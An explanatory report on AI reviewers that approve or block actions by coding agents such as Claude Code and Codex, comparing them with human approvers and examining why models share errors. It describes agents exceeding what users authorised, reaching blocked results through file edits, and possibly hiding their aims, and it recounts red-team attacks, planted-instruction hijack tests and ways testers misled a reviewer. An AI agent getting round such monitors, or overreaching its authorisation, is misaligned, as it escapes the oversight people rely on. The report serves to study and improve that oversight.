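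Developers also run Claude Code unattended, for instance in automated jobs, where there may be nobody to ask. In March 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. According to the November documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore continue past the point where a person would normally take over.

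### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan, who had to enable it themselves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that it would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. It remained optional for large organisations and on other companies' cloud platforms, to give administrators time to evaluate it.

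By November 2026, after the October extension to other Claude apps, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud platform, from version 2.1.283. In March users had to turn on the AI reviewer, but most now get it unless they opt out. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and so do unattended runs for which nobody has chosen a mode. Anyone can switch to manual approval with a key press, and administrators can disable auto mode.

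Some decisions still go to a person even in auto mode. A user or an organisation can write a rule that always requires a prompt, for example before the agent publishes code. Such a rule matches the command only as written, so it misses the same command in another form. Claude Code also asks a terminal user before it deletes something like the whole home folder, and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes.

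### The sandbox boundary in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the computer's operating system confines Codex to a sandbox where, by default, it can change files only in the current workspace and has no network access. Codex therefore needs approval to download a file or edit another folder.

With Auto-review on, a separate reviewing agent decides whether such an action should run and gives a reason. If it approves, the action runs and the main agent continues. If it refuses, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. The main agent must not use a workaround to get the same result.

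OpenAI calls this a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox keeps its limits. But an action that the reviewer approves runs outside the sandbox, just as it would if the user had clicked "approve", so the sandbox offers no protection against a wrong approval.

Trębacz and colleagues give two reasons for making the reviewer a separate agent. The main agent's training rewards it for finishing the user's task, which pushes it to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. OpenAI can also test and improve that decision more easily when it happens in a separate call to the model.

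The reviewer follows a written policy that grades actions by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. The main dangers listed in the policy are sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, permanently weakening security settings, and destroying data.

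Codex interrupts the agent's work if the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed, within a single turn (the work that follows one message from the user). The user can select a refused action from a list and approve it for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Claude Code has a similar category of "hard" refusals, such as for sending secrets to outsiders, which even a user's explicit approval does not override. To proceed, the user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

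### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with a snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

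The user therefore received 3 requests instead of 720. This 240-fold reduction fits OpenAI's statement that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often. OpenAI calls the figures illustrative and says the ratios depend on the task and the customer's sandbox settings. A tighter sandbox would send more actions to the reviewer.

In the snapshot, the sandbox mattered more than the reviewer, because about thirteen actions ran unreviewed for each one the reviewer examined. Users can weaken the sandbox without realising it. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside it. If too many harmless requests need review, OpenAI's advice in its documentation is to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox boundary rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

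The figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were right. All three requests that reached a person began as refusals, so the user could correct the reviewer when it was too strict, but wouldn't have seen a request if the reviewer had approved something dangerous.

People at OpenAI can still find such a mistake afterwards. OpenAI (2026) says that it logs prompts, approval decisions and command results from its internal use of Codex. When a security alert reports unusual behaviour by Codex, another AI agent goes through these logs and presents its analysis to the security team. The team makes the judgement, but works from material that an AI has selected.

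### How the two systems differ

The table compares Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 with OpenAI's from April and May 2026. Anthropic says OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before August 7, so some Codex details may have changed.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer unless someone changes the setting | The AI, in most interactive sessions | The user |
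| Actions that skip the AI reviewer | Read-only actions, most edits in the project folder, actions under narrow user rules | Actions that the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| What the AI reviewer reads | User's messages, tool calls, the project's standing instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 5 by default; Sonnet 4.6 in March | GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning |
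| If the reviewer gives no verdict | The action does not run | The action does not run |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 in a turn, then the turn ends |
| Who sets the policy | Anthropic's defaults, with additions by the organisation and the user | OpenAI's defaults, with changes by the organisation or the user; the organisation's take precedence |

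The two designs differ most in what the reviewer reads. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes both the updates and the results. OpenAI's reviewer can also do read-only lookups, though it rarely does. With this access, it could check where the name "abc123" came from, but it is also exposed to whatever an attacker has put into a file and to the agent's own account of why an action is safe. Anthropic found that giving its own classifier less information worked better on its own test cases, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer would improve if it saw less.

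Codex and Claude Code both block an action when the reviewer fails. Codex does not run an action whose review times out, but it notifies the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe. Claude Code makes an exception for the final check on a subagent. If the classifier is unavailable then, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work.

OpenAI runs its reviewer with little reasoning, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and understanding what the user intended. Every review adds a model call, which OpenAI counts towards the customer's usage. Anthropic stopped charging for review calls on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026.

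People can write the policy for either reviewer in ordinary language, and Anthropic advises customers to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer. These rules are easy to write, but a model has to interpret them. In Claude Code, a developer can also add a personal exception that overrides one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules, though not one of its hard ones. An organisation that needs certainty can use a separate kind of rule, which the software applies before the classifier sees the action and which no user can override. Claude Code ignores classifier rules stored in the project folder, because otherwise anyone who contributed code could add a rule that approves their own commands.

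An AI can also help write the policy. On request, Claude Code scans the project and the commands from recent sessions, then drafts a description of which systems the classifier should trust. It sometimes proposes new rules too. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, and can edit individual entries only after accepting it. If the user accepts the draft without reading it, an AI has decided what the AI reviewer will trust.

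## Do AI approvers catch more dangerous actions than people do?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6 per cent. The people were paid testers working in a practice environment, so the result is better evidence about inattentive review than about careful review. When outside researchers tested auto mode on harder cases, it let through far more than 11 per cent of the actions it should have stopped, but none of them tested people on the same cases.

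### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. At one point in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

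The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a miss rate of 86.4 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11 per cent.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but it can explain only part of the human miss rate, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

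### How much would a person add?

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

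If auto mode and the testers had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands. That is a catch rate of 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone and 13.6 per cent for the testers alone.

The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed (6 of 116). If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. So they were less useful on the commands where auto mode needed help. But six is a small number, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of different commands in the study, so one or two confusing commands could account for the pattern.

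### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic sells auto mode and published the study in the announcement that made it the default. The testers had none of their own data or code at risk, so some may have approved commands they would have refused on their own computers. Knowing about the evaluation could also have made them more careful, so it's hard to say whether the 13.6 per cent is too low or too high for ordinary users.

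The study also covered only one kind of error, a command whose danger is clear from its text. It didn't test whether either reviewer would notice that an agent had misread a policy or drawn the wrong conclusion from a file, as in the refused refund case.

The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Other tests show that auto mode is far from refusing everything on ordinary work, but it may have done better in this experiment partly because it was stricter than the testers.

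The study shows fairly well how auto mode compares with an average user clicking through prompts. Its most important limit is that it doesn't show how auto mode compares with an engineer who reads each command before it runs on a production server.

### People who caught more

People did much better in an experiment outside software development. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

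Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The participants saw fewer, clearer prompts and had no coding task to distract them. The actions also differed, since Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while whether an assistant may add $12 of travel insurance is partly a matter of taste. We can't compare the two rates directly, but they suggest that how much human reviewers catch depends heavily on what they see and how often they are asked.

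A second group had help from an AI filter, which ran 8 of the actions without asking and passed the other 10 to the participant. The filter passed on all 7 overreach actions, but participants blocked only 53.9 per cent of them, slightly less than the people who had reviewed everything. In both groups, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm. Excluding that action, people alone blocked about 68 per cent of the overreach and people with the filter blocked about 60 per cent.

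The experiment was small, and its filter was a single set of decisions by Claude Sonnet 5, not Anthropic's auto mode. It still shows that even an AI reviewer that catches every dangerous action gives limited protection if a person can approve whatever it escalates. Auto mode partly avoids this problem because it usually returns refusals to the agent, not the user.

Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. A third group, which wrote standing rules in advance, saw an average of 10.9 prompts and approved 66.8 per cent of the overreach that reached them. People who reviewed everything saw 18 prompts and approved 40.3 per cent of the overreach. This comparison is weaker because Yan added some participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, and because participants in that group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them.

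### Approval at work

Usage data from Claude Code suggest that many developers pay little attention to permission prompts. Users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions, up from the 93 per cent that Anthropic reported in March 2026. A high approval rate proves little by itself, but users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39 per cent isn't a catch rate, but it does show that users are willing to say no when they have something they can judge.

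Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of command-line users who have written rules to approve shell commands in advance was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Without an AI reviewer, the actions these users' agents take would often go unreviewed.

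Independent survey evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for individual types of action ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

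Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to approve actions without close review. Sixty-one per cent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 67 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer may read every changed line and still miss that the agent read a password file, because reading a file doesn't change the code.

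Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because they suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

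These are the developers' own estimates of their behaviour, and the sample was not representative. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and a paid survey platform, and discarded most of the 583 submissions, largely because people completed them implausibly fast.

People approve harmful actions through inattention, but also because approval prompts give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. The paper's example is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. Reading that prompt more carefully wouldn't help unless the user also opened the script.

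### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared AI and human review in real use. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

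Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from people's own projects, where mistakes have real consequences, so it avoids one weakness of the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grader was also a language model and may share some of the classifier's blind spots. The 6.3 and 2.4 per cent are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to serious harm overall. If the safety systems sometimes flag a session because auto mode has blocked something dangerous, auto mode would also have more flagged sessions without harm, which would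 make its percentage misleadingly low.

### Miss rates and false blocks

Both companies had tested their AI reviewers before the August study, without a human comparison.

| Product | Test material | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
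| Auto mode | Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | Not stated | 9.7% missed (90.3% caught) |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not stated | 0.9% refused (99.1% approved) |

Anthropic calls the 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number" because the cases came from real sessions. The rate represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 11 per cent from the August study is within that range, so the two results don't show that auto mode improved in between.

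Anthropic's employees or its later checks had identified all 52 cases. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people did catch dangerous actions in real work, perhaps including some that auto mode would have allowed. The set also can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Trębacz and colleagues measured OpenAI's 99.1 per cent approval rate on requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9 per cent are disagreements with users. Some may have been false blocks, and in others the reviewer may have been right to object. The 90.3 per cent catch rate comes from artificial cases of unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. We can't rank the two products from these figures, because each company used its own test material.

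Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17 per cent, auto mode stops about 8 of the dangerous actions and lets 2 through. With a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, it also stops about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. So only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous, even though the classifier is right about more than 99 per cent of all actions.

In the same example, the quick filter in Anthropic's classifier would let through fewer than 1 of the 10 dangerous actions if used alone, since it missed 6.6 per cent of the real dangerous actions. But it would also stop about 850 harmless ones, at its false-block rate of 8.5 per cent. Adding the second stage would prevent about 800 of those unnecessary blocks and let roughly one more dangerous action run. Reviewers with the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent would let through 8 or 9 of the 10.

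The figure of 10 dangerous actions is an assumption. If there were only 1, there would still be about 40 false blocks, and only about one block in fifty would be justified.

### Deliberate attacks and the companies' warnings

Accidents and overeager agents are easier to test for than attackers, who can look for whatever the reviewer overlooks. When Apollo Research ran synthetic attacks against auto mode, the classifier missed 12 per cent before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. Anthropic warns against applying this figure to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than what Claude would do unprompted.

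Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. However, even in bypass mode, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average, so there was almost nothing for the reviewer to catch. The reviewer made a larger difference in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster in 2026, wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

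OpenAI warns against relying on the AI reviewer alone, as Anthropic does for high-stakes changes. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, since OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also say that it doesn't protect against an agent that hides its aims, because the agent could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

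### Tests by outside researchers

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a stress test of auto mode with much worse results than Anthropic's. They gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not, such as which systems the agent could touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81 per cent of those that exceeded what the user had authorised went ahead.

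Part of the reason is that 36.8 per cent of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which bypass the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that the classifier judged, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result shows the risk of giving vague instructions, and it predates the changes that Anthropic made before August.

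In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 97 non-coding tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. For each task, they generated actions that the task didn't require and recorded whether each defence would allow them. They weighted the actions by potential harm, so an unnecessary payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at a file. Auto mode allowed 30 per cent of the weighted total, while four research systems in their standard configurations allowed between 8 and 13 per cent.

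Auto mode also refused the fewest legitimate actions of the five systems, between 4 and 8 of 316 (1.3 to 2.5 per cent) depending on the run, while the others refused at least 5 per cent of the same actions. It could also distinguish between similar actions. In a task where the user wanted a rent payment raised to 1,200, it allowed that amount but refused to set the payment to 0 or 0.01.

Many of the unnecessary actions were harmless, so the 30 per cent is not a miss rate for dangerous actions. Anthropic designed auto mode to stop dangerous actions, not to limit an agent to what its task requires. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to instruct the agent to propose each action and could score only the ones it agreed to propose. They put those instructions in the system prompt, the background text that an operator gives a model. When they put the same instructions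 in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, as one would expect from a reviewer that treats the user's messages as authorisation.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test involving commands whose danger isn't visible in their text. One example is "make clean && make", a standard way to remove old build files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile, so a reviewer that sees only the command can't tell whether it will remove just temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

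Researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode as the reviewer, harm occurred in 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6 per cent with no reviewer. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8 per cent with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no reviewer.

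Wu and colleagues ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. The runs without a reviewer appear to have used a different agent program, which may account for some of the difference. Each system attempted each task only once. The researchers were also comparing auto mode with their own system, Caper.

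Caper runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives an AI reviewer a short report of the effects, and undoes them if the reviewer objects. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the hidden dangers and from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on the broader set. This comparison is fairer than the one with no reviewer, and it suggests that the reviewing model could judge the danger when given a report of the effects. Caper can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a message already sent, so the researchers cut off network access.

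A person who approves commands one at a time faces the same difficulty as auto mode, because the permission prompt shows the command but not its effects. Greater suspicion doesn't solve the problem either. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins without the report, but only 1 per cent with it.

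## Why can a second AI miss the errors of the first?

A second AI catches the first one's errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Current language models share many of their errors, even when they come from different companies. In a test published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than nine times in ten, but they tended to be wrong on the same cases. A reviewer from another company can find some additional errors, but it can't find an error if doing so requires a fact that neither model has.

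### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose the shop's model decides 10,000 refund requests and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which makes 500 wrong decisions. A second model with the same error rate decides every case again, and an employee correctly resolves any disagreement. A wrong decision then survives only if both models are wrong about the same case. The probability of this is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

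where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation of the errors. The first term is how often both models would be wrong by coincidence, and the second is the additional overlap. The correlation is 0 if an error by one model makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases.

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong decisions that survive | Reviewer's miss rate | Right decisions the reviewer disputes |
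|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5% | 475 |
| 0.5 | About 262 | 52.5% | About 238 |
| 1 | 500 | 100% | 0 |

The reviewer is 95 per cent accurate in every row, so the shop couldn't tell which row it was in by testing the reviewer alone. It would have to run both models on the same cases, with known answers, and count how often both are wrong. If both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the reviewer's miss rate is p + ρ(1 − p). When errors are rare, the miss rate is close to ρ.

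The last column shows why a correlated reviewer can seem better in daily use. The independent reviewer wrongly disputes 475 decisions, and an employee has to sort them out. The reviewer with a correlation of 1 never disputes anything, so it saves the employee time but catches no errors.

The formula fits yes-or-no decisions. If a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would alert the employee. Some studies therefore count how often two models choose the same wrong answer.

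### Shared errors in human-written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each program on the same million random test cases.

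The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent (calculated from the reported test statistic). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because they appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson also didn't think the specification caused them. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made the same mistakes there. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

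Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, and this mistake appeared across languages and companies.

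Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About 68 per cent of all possible trios never failed, although most of those trios contained two programs that never failed on their own. Additional opinions are therefore still useful when errors are correlated, but less useful than they would be if errors were independent.

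### How often language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared every pair of models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

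When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were again strongly correlated with one another.

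Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, tended to share more errors. They also found that more accurate models shared more errors with each other, even after controlling for company and architecture. So an organisation that chooses the two most accurate models may get two whose remaining errors overlap heavily.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If c is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, the similarity is

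(c − e) / (1 − e).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The observed agreement also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models on two sets of hard questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

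Work on 2026 models suggests the overlap remains large. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8 per cent, the formula above implies that one of these models would miss about 60 per cent of another's errors.

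Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed, but they used weaker models that made many more errors. A few bad labels could matter more for models that are wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

Adding reviewers brings quickly diminishing returns. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.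 All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right only 91 per cent of the time.

Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. But the comparison favours the humans, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators and deliberately included items on which people disagree. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings.

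The overlap extends beyond questions with fixed answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for grading and found that both kinds were often wrong in the same places.

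None of these studies establishes the cause. Plausible explanations include overlapping training data, similar training methods, and the difficulty of the cases that accurate models still get wrong. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did on each item, the correlation between the leading models hardly changed on their main test.

### Favouritism or shared error?

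A reviewer may also overrate work because it came from the same model or a similar one. Goel and colleagues cite 2024 research by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence that language models favour their own output. This bias differs from a shared error, which would lead a reviewer to approve a wrong refusal whoever wrote it. A reviewer that favours its own work would approve its own wrong refusal but reject the same one from another model.

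Early tests often counted how frequently a model preferred its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that such counts can confuse bias with quality, because a model that writes better answers should prefer them. Among the ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 gave its own output raw scores 1.09 points higher than other models' output, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

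*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reached a different result. It compared how the judge that wrote an answer ranked it with how outside judges ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding authorship would do little to prevent it.

These results may not conflict. If a model has learned a wrong dose for a drug, it will give that dose in its answer and then rate the answer highly. Outside judges that have learned the right dose will rate it lower, and the measure will record self-preference even though the model didn't favour itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, which would measure how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from another model of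 similar ability, and count only that difference as favouritism.

A judge can also be too generous to models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, one large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41 per cent.

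An organisation that uses the same model to make and review decisions should expect the review to miss more errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking solutions were more likely to accept wrong ones from themselves or their own family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from being checked by a model in another family.

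### A reviewer from another company

One remedy is to have a different company's model do the review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7 per cent of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent.

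That difference was statistically significant, but the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The reviews by Claude come from Song's earlier preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. The headline figures come from one of the more favourable combinations of runs, and even there the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

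Claude's score for finding errors without raising false alarms was 28.6 per cent in a new session and 27.1 per cent in the conversation where it had written the text. The difference was not significant, so another copy of the first agent with an empty history shouldn't count as an independent reviewer.

Using a different model as the reviewer can also make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code by GPT-5.5, and the revisions fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. With the roles reversed, the revisions fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own code, the revisions fixed 21 programs and broke 6, so most of the benefit in the first case may have come from reviewing the code at all rather than from using a different model.

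*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) also found that models reviewing their own work flagged the most errors but didn't improve the final answers. A cheaper model from another family flagged fewer errors but was right more often when it intervened, and it improved the answers the most.

A reviewer chosen only because it makes different errors can wrongly dispute many correct decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models, but the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time. Suppose a leading model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. By the formula, a second leading model would catch about 32 of the errors and wrongly dispute about 32 correct decisions. A small model would catch about 44 errors but wrongly dispute about 300 correct decisions.

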